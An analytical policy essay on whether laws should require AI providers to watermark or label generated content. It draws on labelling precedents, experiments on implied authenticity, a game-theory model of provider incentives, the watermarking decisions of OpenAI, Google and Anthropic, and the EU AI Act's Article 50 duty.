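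Average coverage can also be high while coverage of deceptive images, which matters most, is low, because people who want to deceive have a reason to pick tools that do not mark. Suppose that of every 100 images, 29 are harmless AI pictures, one is a deceptive AI fake, and the other 70 are not AI-generated. If providers mark 99% of the harmless AI pictures but only half of the fakes, overall coverage is above 97%. Yet the chance that an unmarked image is a deceptive fake falls only from 1% without any marking to 0.7%. To judge whether a mandate works, regulators should therefore measure coverage among fakes that circulate in scams or political disputes, as well as among AI images in general.

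China shows how much content a mandate can reach. On 1 September 2026, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026), Beijing's internet regulator reported that 68 large companies had labelled 597 billion items at generation and more than 800 million at distribution. These figures do not give a coverage rate, because nobody knows how many AI-made items went out without a label.

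### What marking costs

The cost per item is small. SynthID-Text barely slowed the model in Google's test, and Beijing's hundreds of billions of labelled items would be hard to explain if each one were expensive. Fixed costs are a better objection, since every provider needs a detector and has to maintain it. California's duty originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. In 2026 the state extended it to all publicly accessible systems, but let providers send users to a third party's verification tool instead of building their own. A company may lose more from customers leaving for a rival that doesn't watermark its output, but a rule binding every provider would mostly remove that cost.

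Fábrega and colleagues give two more reasons for government action that do not depend on coverage. Policy can speed up common standards, without which each company's marks need a separate detector. It can also lead to independent tests of whether the marks work. Because no transparency tool is enough on its own, they also suggest teaching the public that a video is not foolproof evidence of what it shows.

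Even if all four premises are roughly right, the case for a legal minimum also assumes that compulsory disclosure changes what people or companies do. Older labelling laws provide evidence on whether it does.

### What compulsory labels have achieved elsewhere

Trans fat labelling is the most encouraging precedent. Since January 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration has required packaged foods to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, on the nutrition panel. *Levels of Plasma trans-Fatty Acids in Non-Hispanic White Adults in the United States in 2000 and 2009* (Vesper and colleagues, 2012) compared blood samples from the two years and found that levels had fallen by 58%. Labelling was not the only cause, because New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants during the same period and the fat received a lot of bad publicity. In 2015 the agency went beyond labelling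 and moved to take the main source of artificial trans fat out of the food supply.

Shoppers were probably not the main reason for the fall. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies of various food labels. Labels reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6%. Manufacturers could list zero trans fat on the packet if they changed their recipes, and they cut the artificial trans fat in their products by 64.3%, although only three studies measured this.

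Trans-fat labels did most of their good by prompting food makers to remove the fat from their products. That route is largely closed to AI marks, because a provider cannot make its images less artificial. The only ways to avoid a mark are to leave it out or, for a publisher, to use a real photograph. Providers that want their images to look clean therefore have an incentive to evade the marking requirement.

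US disclosure of bioengineered food is a closer comparison because it also concerns how a product was made, not whether it is good or bad. Congress passed the law in 2016, the Department of Agriculture wrote the rules in 2018, and compliance became mandatory in January 2022. Manufacturers could choose printed words, a symbol, a scannable code or a text-message service. The rules exempted highly refined foods, such as some sugars and oils, in which tests no longer find modified genetic material. Shoppers therefore could not assume that a food without a disclosure came from a conventional crop, just as viewers cannot assume that a screenshot without a watermark shows a picture taken by a camera.

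The best evidence on outcomes comes from Vermont, which briefly required plain printed wording on genetically engineered food in 2016, before the federal law overrode it. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country. They found that opposition to such food fell by 19% in Vermont after the labels appeared, although food companies had feared it would rise. This suggests that a label about how something was made need not stigmatise it, at least once people are used to the label, and that providers who expect AI marks to drive users away may be too pessimistic. But the evidence covers one small state over a short time, and the surveys measured attitudes, not purchases.

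Among product labels, the tracking dots of colour laser printers most closely resemble a watermark. Many models print a faint pattern of yellow dots on every page, which encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. The dots were meant to help investigators trace counterfeit money. No public statute in the United States required them; a small number of manufacturers added them in cooperation with governments, so the precedent supports voluntary adoption as much as a mandate. There is little evidence of how well the dots work. In 2017, when a news site published a scan of a leaked National Security Agency report, outside researchers read the dots and recovered the printer's serial number and the time of printing. But according to the FBI's sworn account, it found the leaker using the agency's own records of who had printed the document. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation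 of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to mask the dots by adding more of them.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that mandated disclosure rarely improves decisions. Lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read, understand and use it, and at least one of these steps usually fails. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, found that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. People also rarely click on Meta's "AI info" label, which suggests that AI labels attract little more curiosity, although viewers can read the label itself without clicking.

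### Where the comparison breaks down

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies to notices that people have to read. Software can check every uploaded file for a hidden mark, and a platform can use the result to slow the spread of a suspect video or help investigators, whether or not any viewer pays attention. This is the strongest reply to the pessimists, and a reason to judge a mandate for hidden marks separately from one for visible labels. Hidden marks have this advantage only if platforms look for them and act on what they find. If platforms only show viewers a label, the mark's effect again depends on people reading it.

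Food also keeps its label until someone opens the packet, while a digital file may lose its mark before it reaches the viewer. Combining two kinds of mark would partly solve this, as would requiring platforms to preserve marks. With either measure, a missing mark would still be a less reliable sign that a file is not AI-generated than a blank line on a nutrition panel is that a nutrient is absent.

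A harder problem for the comparison is that a nutrition label lists something the buyer cares about directly. Viewers mostly want to know whether a claim is true, and AI origin is only loosely connected to that. A charity may illustrate a true report with an AI image, and a liar may put a false caption on a real photograph. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the point that a label about source supplies a category, not evidence about the item itself. Supporters can reply that origin is still useful because a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera was there. That is right for news photographs and recordings, but much less persuasive for an essay or an advertising slogan, where the words are as true or false as if a person had written them.

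Finally, content is speech, and courts review laws that compel statements about speech more strictly than laws that require a list of ingredients. This objection is stronger against visible labels than against marks that only software can read.

### How AI labels change belief and sharing

Labeling an image as AI-made modestly reduces belief in it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI image that had actually circulated. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary, and the label "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a notice that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.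 The plain AI label did not significantly affect whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a larger effect among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Participants saw twelve posts, half with AI images and half with real news photographs, and judged whether each event had taken place. An "AI-generated" label lowered the rating of an AI image by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label had nearly the same effect, which suggests that people treated both as a general warning and paid little attention to the wording.

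All the images in the American experiments were misleading, so any drop in belief counted as an improvement. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, corrected for this by using both true and false claims, and both AI and human-made images. Their 1,354 participants, half from the EU and half from the United States, judged 24 posts. One group saw no labels, a second saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third saw labels, some of which were wrong.

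Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they were not. But participants in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims that had AI images, and more likely to believe false claims that had human-made images. On Höltervennhoff and colleagues' measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, where zero means not at all, participants scored 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop is small and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse judges, though stronger evidence that labels do not make them better. Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that a claim was false. Even so, 75.7% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

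Other experiments also found that labels make people less likely to believe true content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, reports that labels lowered both belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, including when the claims were true. Lin and Zhang tested science posts on 433 people and found that disclosing AI authorship made correct information less credible but false information more credible. For text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found lower perceived accuracy but few wider effects in a representative sample of British adults. Most such studies lack a representative sample.

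Labels have less effect on opinions about policy. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed policy arguments to 1,601 Americans. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages moved people's views by almost ten points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, and most participants believed the label. Ignoring who wrote an argument may be sensible, since its quality depends on its reasons. But a legislature should not expect labels to make mass-produced AI propaganda less persuasive.

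These findings come from surveys in which people were paid to look at posts. In an ordinary feed, where people scroll past a post in seconds, the effects could be weaker because viewers don't notice the label, or stronger because they rely on it as a shortcut. The experiments support a visible label as a small nudge against fake images, but not as a test of truth. Anyone who promises that a mandate will reduce misinformation in general is overstating the evidence.

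### Implied authenticity

The side effect on unlabelled content matters most for the design of a law. Psychologists first found it with fact-checks. When some headlines have a "false" tag, people believe the untagged ones slightly more because they assume somebody has checked them. Implied authenticity is the same inference about AI labels, in which people take the lack of a label as a sign that content is not AI-generated.

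Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment to detect this effect. In the two groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images had one. Seeing these labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the size of the direct effect. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and a statistically insignificant 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. These estimates suggest that the labels mainly helped people believe real photographs, which would be a benefit, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two kinds of image really differ. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled content, in a sample more than twelve times as large.

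*It Works When It Works* is the main counter-evidence. After seeing labelled AI images, its participants were hardly more likely to think that people had made the unlabelled ones. The paper's explanation is that two reactions opposed each other. The missing label made an image seem more authentic, but the earlier labels made viewers more suspicious of everything. If that is correct, either reaction could be stronger on a real platform, depending on how many labels people see and how much they trust them.

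The German figures allow a rough check on whether partial labelling does more harm than good. If labels reach a share c of AI images, the average change in their perceived authenticity is −0.091c + 0.019(1 − c). This is zero when c is about 17%, and above that share labels reduce belief in AI images overall. If the spillover were five times as large, perhaps because the public had come to trust the system, the threshold would be about 51%. On these numbers, a mandate can be worth having even if some AI images remain unlabelled.

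Averages make partial labelling look better than it is, though, because the fakes that escape a label are likely to be the ones made to deceive. Pawelczyk and colleagues object to judging the spillover only by its ratio to the direct effect, because even a small rise in belief can do damage when it applies to a large amount of unlabelled misinformation.

Supporters of a mandate can cite implied authenticity as an argument against voluntary marking. When one company marks its images, other companies' unmarked images become slightly more believable. Universal marking removes this problem, but a mandate with gaps does not. A law that covers the large commercial services but misses non-compliant tools makes whatever those tools produce more believable. The effect may even be stronger than under voluntary marking, because people who know that marking is compulsory have more reason to assume that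 unmarked images are real. None of these experiments compared mandatory with voluntary marking, so this is conjecture, but it is the reason to worry about exemptions that seem minor.

Even if all AI-generated content were marked, the marking could make false claims with human-made images more believable. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the false claims that gained belief were those with human-made images, which were correctly unlabelled. The gain did not differ detectably between the group whose labels were all correct and the group whose labels were partly wrong. Someone can put a new date on an old flood photograph without using AI, and better AI marking may make that photograph slightly more convincing.

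### California's retreat from visible labels

California's 2024 statute required large providers to embed a hidden mark in AI-generated content and to offer users the option of adding a visible one. An amendment that became law on 30 September 2026 kept the hidden mark but removed the duty to offer the visible one. In a statement reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both bills, gave as one reason that visible labels "create a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic" and that labelled content is suspect, whether or not either inference is justified.

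The legislature instead gave a narrower reason in the findings of the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026): when an item's visible and hidden information conflict, people lose trust in both the record of its origin and whoever appears in it. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group that supported other parts of the bill, objected to the deletion, arguing that visible disclosures are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

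Becker's argument fits the experiments reasonably well. An optional visible label is close to the worst case for implied authenticity, since honest users will add it and deceivers will not. A hidden mark on every image avoids that selection. But the committee describes a three-part plan in which AI content gets one kind of mark, much camera content gets another, and platforms display both prominently. Once a platform shows users an AI label, they can again draw conclusions from its absence, so the problem largely remains.

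Marks on camera content may help more than better wording would. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites earlier work in which the effect on unlabelled items persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants, so a disclaimer on a help page is unlikely to be enough. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms also certify authentic material, and point to YouTube, which shows "Captured with a camera" when a video's signed metadata supports it. If platforms used both kinds of mark, unmarked pictures would form a third group of unknown origin, and viewers would have less reason to assume they were real.

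## Why companies mark or do not mark their output without a law

Some companies mark their AI output without a law, even though they bear most of the cost and much of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise fall for a fake. Google watermarked images, video and text before any Western law required it, and OpenAI attached signed metadata to its pictures from early 2024. At that time OpenAI also had a working text watermark but left it switched off. The private incentives evidently differ between media and between companies.

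### What a company gains and loses

When a fake picture makes the news, a provider with a good watermark detector can quickly check whether its own system made it. This helps the company if it can rule itself out, but may hurt it if the picture is its own, because without a mark journalists might never have been able to identify the source. Reputation is therefore a much stronger reason to mark output for a market leader, which people would suspect anyway, than for a small provider that few people have heard of.

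Demand from business customers, such as publishers and advertisers, is a steadier reason for companies to mark their output, but some of that demand exists only because the customers have legal duties of their own. For example, Anthropic gives its text detector to selected enterprises that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act.

Marking also lets a developer detect its own past output and filter it out of training data. This matters because developers train new models on text and pictures from the web, and training repeatedly on the output of earlier models can make new ones less varied and less accurate. A developer usually cannot filter out other companies' output, because it lacks their keys, so the benefit grows with its market share. A company may also mark its output in the hope of preventing or influencing a law. If it has a working scheme when legislators start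 drafting, the legal minimum may resemble that scheme.

One reason not to mark output is that many customers don't want anyone to know they used AI. Some are students who cheat, but others have better reasons. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* imagines a researcher who is not a native English speaker and asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The paper would carry the same watermark as a list of productivity tips that Claude wrote on its own. Media companies may also worry about how their audiences will react. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something.

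Marking also creates ongoing work. The provider has to run a detector, decide who may use it, and respond to people who say the detector wrongly flagged their work. A chatbot company can end up judging a dispute between a student and a university. All these losses are larger if a rival offers unmarked output of similar quality.

### Why silence does not give AI content away

Economists have a well-known argument that sellers will disclose quality without a law. Suppose the quality of a product varies evenly from 0 to 100, each seller can prove its own quality for free, and buyers know this. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume average quality and pay 50, so every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 25, so those above 25 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only sellers with the worst products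 stay silent, and buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

The unravelling argument applies poorly to AI content. If viewers value a real photograph more than a synthetic one, photographers and newspapers gain from disclosure. By that argument, they will certify their pictures as genuine, and viewers will then assume everything else is synthetic. An AI provider could disclose only that its images are synthetic, which would make viewers value them less, so it has no reason to mark them. An unregulated market might therefore produce many camera credentials and few AI marks.

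Even that outcome requires viewers to be suspicious of unmarked content. Most of the experiments on implied authenticity found a slight tendency to trust it instead. As long as viewers do, a provider can profit from leaving out the mark.

The argument works better when a business is choosing a provider. A news agency cares how well the provider's marks work, and it can ask every bidder for detection rates. But unravelling also requires claims that buyers can check. Providers keep the settings of their text watermarks secret, and Nemecek and colleagues found no deployed system with published error rates at the scale of real use, so a careless provider can make the same promise as a careful one. A law that required independent tests but not marking might be enough to make this part of the market work. It would not help people deceived by a fake, since they don't choose the provider.

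### A game with two providers

Suppose two companies sell similar AI systems and each decides whether to mark its output. The table uses invented numbers to show one company's profit for each combination of choices, and the same figures apply to the other company.

| | Rival does not mark | Rival marks |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not mark | 100 | 110 |
| Company marks | 90 | 106 |

Suppose two competing companies each earn 100 if neither marks its output. If only one marks, it loses 10 to its rival. If both mark, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns 106, perhaps because business customers pay more for output they can trace. But not marking is what economists call a dominant choice, because it earns a company more whatever its rival does. The company earns 100 instead of 90 if the rival does not mark, and 110 instead of 106 if the rival does. Both companies therefore end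 up with 100 although both would prefer 106, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

A mandate adds an expected penalty for not marking, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 60 with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement is an expected penalty of 6. The expected penalty is subtracted from both figures in the row for not marking. Without it, a company gains an extra 4 by leaving out the mark if its rival marks, and an extra 10 if its rival does not. An expected penalty below 4 therefore leaves not marking the better choice whatever the rival does, and one above 10 makes marking the better choice in both cases.

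When the penalty is between 4 and 10, each company does best by copying the other, so it is stable for both to mark or for neither to. Which outcome occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. If a company thinks its rival will mark with probability p, its average gain from not marking is 4p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 6p, and it marks when the penalty exceeds that amount. With a penalty of 7, it needs to think the rival is more likely than not to mark. With a penalty of 5, it needs to be more than 83% sure. A public code with many prominent signatories can raise that confidence, and then a fairly weak penalty may be enough.

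If joint marking is worth 115 to each company instead of 106, a company whose rival marks earns 115 by marking too and 110 by not marking. Both companies marking and neither marking are then stable outcomes, even without a penalty, and a company marks if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. An industry pledge or a shared standard could create that belief without a law.

Repetition can also encourage marking under the original payoffs. Suppose the companies choose again every quarter, and each marks until it sees the other stop. A company that stops gains 4 for one quarter and loses 6 in every quarter after that. Marking is the better choice as long as a company values next quarter's profit at 40% or more of this quarter's. If the rival needs two quarters to notice, the threshold rises to 63%. A company normally cannot detect a rival's text watermark, so voluntary agreements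 on text are hard for members to police. Signed metadata on images is much easier to check.

The game counts only the companies' profits, so it omits the people harmed by fakes and the providers beyond the law's reach. If many customers left both companies for a foreign service that doesn't mark its output, each company might earn 95 when both mark. A mandate would then cost the companies money, and only its benefits to everyone else could justify it.

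To judge which version is closest to reality, it would help to know how many customers leave a company that marks its output when its competitors don't, where those customers go, what business customers pay for marked output, and whether companies also mark output where no law requires it. Decisions by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provide some of this information.

### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

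In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had an unreleased tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing. According to The Decoder's summary of the report (2024), the company had discussed the project for about two years, the tool had been ready for about one, and releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, quoted the newspaper's account of two surveys from April 2023. In a worldwide survey commissioned by OpenAI, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations. Close to 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a competitor did not.

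That last question describes a company that marks its output when its rivals don't. If those users had cut their use by a third, total use would have fallen by about 10%, which happens to match the drop from 100 to 90 in the invented game. But people often don't do what they say in surveys, and the reported figures don't show how users would react if every rival marked too. The contrast between the two surveys is more informative, because most of the public liked the idea of detection while a large minority of customers said they would use the product less. This is what one would expect if the benefits go mainly to people who don't pay for the product.

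Willison concluded that, with several capable models on the market, a watermark was ineffective and put the company that added it at a competitive disadvantage. In *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), Daily Nous asked whether this was an especially hard collective action problem to solve, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

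None of the reasons OpenAI itself published against watermarking its text was commercial. An August 2024 update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described the company's text watermark as highly accurate and effective even against local changes such as paraphrasing. The watermark was weaker against changes to the whole text, such as running it through a translation system, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI was also concerned that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. It added that even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when people check very large amounts of text. At a rate of one in a thousand, for example, a detector that checked ten million human-written essays would wrongly flag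 10,000.

OpenAI preferred to start by marking images and audio, which it said were widely considered a greater risk than text. For text, it was also looking into signed metadata, which produces no false positives.

These technical points are sound, and later tests of text watermarks support the one about rewording. But they don't fully explain the decision, because Google faced the same problems and released its watermark anyway. A watermark is also still useful if a determined cheat can remove it, since many people will not bother. The published reasons and the commercial one both favoured waiting, and there is not enough evidence to tell how much each mattered.

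The EU duty later changed some of these incentives. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an invisible watermark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI said it was starting in one region to learn from real use.

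The new method, textGrain, may not be the one OpenAI held back in 2024. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. Results were much worse for mathematics. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

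OpenAI still had doubts when it began to mark text. It marks text by default where the law applies and lets its customers choose elsewhere. This is the clearest evidence that the law changed what a major provider did with text. OpenAI had the tool ready for about three years without voluntarily marking text, though it might eventually have done so without a law.

### Google's SynthID, and why OpenAI adopted it for images

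Google, by contrast, has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, although the 2023 White House pledge covered only audio and visual content. According to the commentator mvidmar, Google applied its SynthID watermark to text from Gemini, pictures from Imagen and Gemini, audio from Lyria, and video from Veo 3. By the same account, Google was the only operator in the world with a text watermark in production by mid-2026.

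Google's position in the market may explain why it marks its output without a law. It runs a search engine, a video platform and a large advertising business, so it suffers some of the harm from untraceable fakes that a company selling only a chatbot leaves to others. It also collects large amounts of web data for training and benefits from recognising its own output there. In the game, the payoff from marking alone may be above 100 for Google even if it is 90 for a rival. Google's conduct would then be a poor guide to what other providers would do without a law.

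Google's customers may also not have noticed its watermark. The company published its text method in 2024, but according to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic's announcement two years later brought text watermarking to wider public attention. A mark can reduce demand only if customers know about it, so a company that marks its output without announcing it may lose few customers, at least until a newspaper or a competitor mentions the mark.

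On 19 May 2026, OpenAI added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API through a partnership with Google. The images already carried signed metadata, and OpenAI presented the watermark as a backup in case that metadata is lost. In the same announcement, it released a preview of its public checking tool. It extended SynthID to supported audio on 31 July, two days before the EU duty began.

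No law in force in the EU or the United States required these image marks in May, but the EU deadline was so close that OpenAI's earlier adoption of metadata is better evidence of private motives. In 2024 OpenAI predicted that people would come to expect such information as more companies adopted the standard. The version of the game in which joint marking is worth 115 uses the same reasoning, that each new adopter makes marking more attractive to the next.

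OpenAI announced no regional limit for its image watermark, but it marks text by default only in the EU. The same law covers both, so the company evidently expects the two kinds of mark to affect its business differently. A designer rarely loses anything if software can tell that ChatGPT made a picture, while a person who submits an essay or a client report may lose a great deal. OpenAI also didn't have to develop an image watermark, because a rival had already built a good one. Large providers may therefore need little more than coordination to mark images. Text looks more like the original game, in which every company gains by leaving out the mark.

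### Claude's watermark and the customers who left

In the second week of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed on its support pages that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generated, worldwide, and that users could not turn the watermark off. It published a technical explanation on 14 August. Anthropic said it was adding the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act. It applied the mark globally because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region".

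The AI researcher Raschka wondered why Anthropic had not limited the mark to EU users, since watermarking happens while the model is running and requires no retraining. A reader replied that the Act also covers output used in the EU, wherever the user who requested it lives. Two months later, OpenAI limited its own default to the EU, which showed that a company can at least try a regional approach. As a result, the European law has changed what Claude writes for customers in Texas or Japan, but their ChatGPT text remains unmarked.

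Users reacted within days. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants and call the episode the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking. Some users feared that the mark secretly identified them, others considered it pointless because they thought it was easy to remove, and still others found it sinister because they thought it was impossible to remove. Within a week, a tool advertised as removing the watermark had collected more than ten thousand stars, which work like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

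Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected to the watermark on principle. Anthropic's support page had promised that the mark would not affect meaning, quality or readability. The blog took that promise literally and argued that a writing tool should not give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to plant clues about where a text came from. On this view, the mark is objectionable even when readers in a test notice no difference, because some words are chosen partly to serve the provider instead of purely to serve the writer.

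Anthropic's best answer to the objection that watermarking makes output worse is an analogy with Monopoly. If players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die, the game is just as random and nobody plays worse, but someone who knows pi can later tell which method they used. The watermark likewise replaces one source of chance with another. This answers the objection if Claude uses the non-distortionary setting, but outsiders cannot confirm that it does.

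Many of the people who left had a more practical concern. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises reporting by Business Insider, which found dozens of posts on X from people who said they had cancelled. Business Insider interviewed four of them. Some worried about what clients, employers or institutions would do if they detected that Claude had been involved. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026) describes one of the four, a public-policy worker who dropped a plan that starts at $100 a month. He feared that his own writing would carry a mark after Claude had only translated it or checked the spelling, and he was moving to Cursor and Grok.

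Offices had the same worry. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could put an AI watermark on press releases that people had drafted and Claude had only tidied up or translated. The worry is justified for translations but probably exaggerated for light corrections, because few of the words in a lightly corrected text are Claude's.

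Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations since the announcement. The company had 300,000 business customers as early as September 2025, so its cancellation rate could easily have stayed flat despite a few dozen angry posts. But the claim is the company's own, made within days of the news and without figures. Customers on annual contracts could not have left by then, and people who never sign up don't appear in cancellation numbers.

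Some coverage looked for the watermark's effect in sales data. *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, reported that growth at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had fallen to 5.2%, and mentioned the watermark, new usage limits and competition from OpenAI's Codex. The data ended on 10 August, about when the complaints began, which is too early to show whether the watermark affected sales.

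For roughly two months, Claude's new models marked their text by default and ChatGPT did not, which is close to a company marking alone. Anthropic suffered much less visible damage than OpenAI's 2023 survey would have suggested. Two possible reasons are that Gemini's text was also marked and that customers expected ChatGPT to follow. Anthropic encouraged this expectation by telling users that watermarking "won't be specific to Claude", since other major developers had signed the same code. A company that marked voluntarily could not have given its customers that assurance. The episode suggests that marking does a company little harm when customers believe every large provider will soon do it, but it is weaker evidence about a company that marks with no law behind it.

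Anthropic has since extended the watermark to models it released before August and to Claude output that customers buy through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It says text from six older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Developers who strongly object to the mark therefore still have a partial way to avoid it.

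### The case for leaving marking to the market

The strongest argument against a mandate is that companies set sensible priorities without one. Large providers marked images first, where marks survive ordinary handling and fakes do obvious harm. Most left text unmarked, where translation can erase the mark and a false positive can seriously harm a student. A careful regulator might have set the same priorities. On this view, the people who knew the technology best made a reasonable decision not to mark text before 2026, and the law overrode it.

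Companies know the technology best, but they have little reason to consider harm to people who are not their customers. Google's decision to mark text also shows that informed companies disagreed about whether to do so. Companies' expertise is a persuasive reason not to impose a strict duty to mark short texts, for which measured detection rates are poor. It is a much weaker reason to leave the marking of images voluntary, because companies that had already chosen to mark images lose little when a law makes their rivals do the same.

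Critics also expect a mandate to burden small firms, because the fixed cost of a detector would take up a larger share of their revenue. If a detector cost €300,000 a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with €300 million and 30% for one with €1 million. The engineer Goedecke reads the EU code as eventually obliging AI labs to offer a free watermark service to every EU citizen, which a large company could do far more easily than a start-up. Large, established companies may welcome such a rule because it keeps smaller rivals out.

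The burden on a small firm depends on whether it builds on another company's model or trains its own. A firm that builds its product on Claude gets text that is already watermarked, at no extra charge, though Anthropic tells such customers to assess their own legal duties. A firm that trains its own model can use published tools. Google has released code for SynthID-Text, OpenAI plans to make textGrain open source, and C2PA is an open standard. The main remaining cost is running a detector, which California reduces by letting a provider rely on a third party's checking tool. A shared public detector would reduce it further. Exempting small providers would be a worse remedy, because anyone planning to deceive people could choose an exempt provider.

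The objection that a high legal minimum could increase Google's market power is harder to answer. By August 2026, OpenAI's images and audio carried Google's SynthID, and Claude's text carried a watermark based on Google's published method. If the minimum led the remaining providers to turn to Google too, Google could influence prices and terms for its competitors, and a flaw in one family of watermarks could weaken several companies' marks at once.

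Some of this concentration would have happened anyway, since OpenAI chose SynthID for images before the duty applied. The danger is also smaller for text, where Anthropic could adapt a published method and use its own key. A law can set a minimum that several methods can meet, and it can also require the owner of any scheme that becomes a de facto standard to license it on fair terms.

Finally, critics argue that a mandate freezes technology at an early stage. Once a company has built a compliant system, it has little reason to replace it, and regulators are slow to approve unfamiliar methods. A study of text marking for the European Commission (2026), published three months before the duty began, assessed existing techniques on effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability and found them promising, with reservations. A legislature that waits for the technology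 to mature can avoid choosing a poor method. In 2024, OpenAI was interested in signed metadata as an alternative to watermarks for text.

The first months under the EU duty, however, offer some evidence that a legal deadline can encourage new methods. OpenAI developed textGrain instead of adopting SynthID for text. Rijo reports that textGrain matched or beat the other approaches, including SynthID, in OpenAI's own comparisons, but OpenAI gave no figures. The deadline may still have directed effort towards watermarks and away from metadata or other ways of recording where a text came from. A law that sets performance levels and a date for revising them leaves more room for alternatives.

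## What the laws in force require

The EU's AI Act names four qualities that marking must have and leaves companies to work out how to achieve them. California's statute lists the facts that a hidden mark must convey. Neither law sets the share of marked items that a detector must find. China's rules are the most detailed, and its compulsory standard even sets the size of the lettering on a labelled picture.

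### The duty in Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. Their output must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted in the European Commission's code of practice. A provider that watermarked its output but let nobody check for the watermark would arguably meet only the first of these requirements.

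The provider's technical solutions must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Article 50 does not define these words, but the code gives them a working meaning. According to the law firm PLMJ, a solution is effective if people can access and understand the detection results. No metric exists for this, so companies have to assess it from the user's point of view. In 2025, Souverain instead took "effective" to mean that the mark does not spoil the output.

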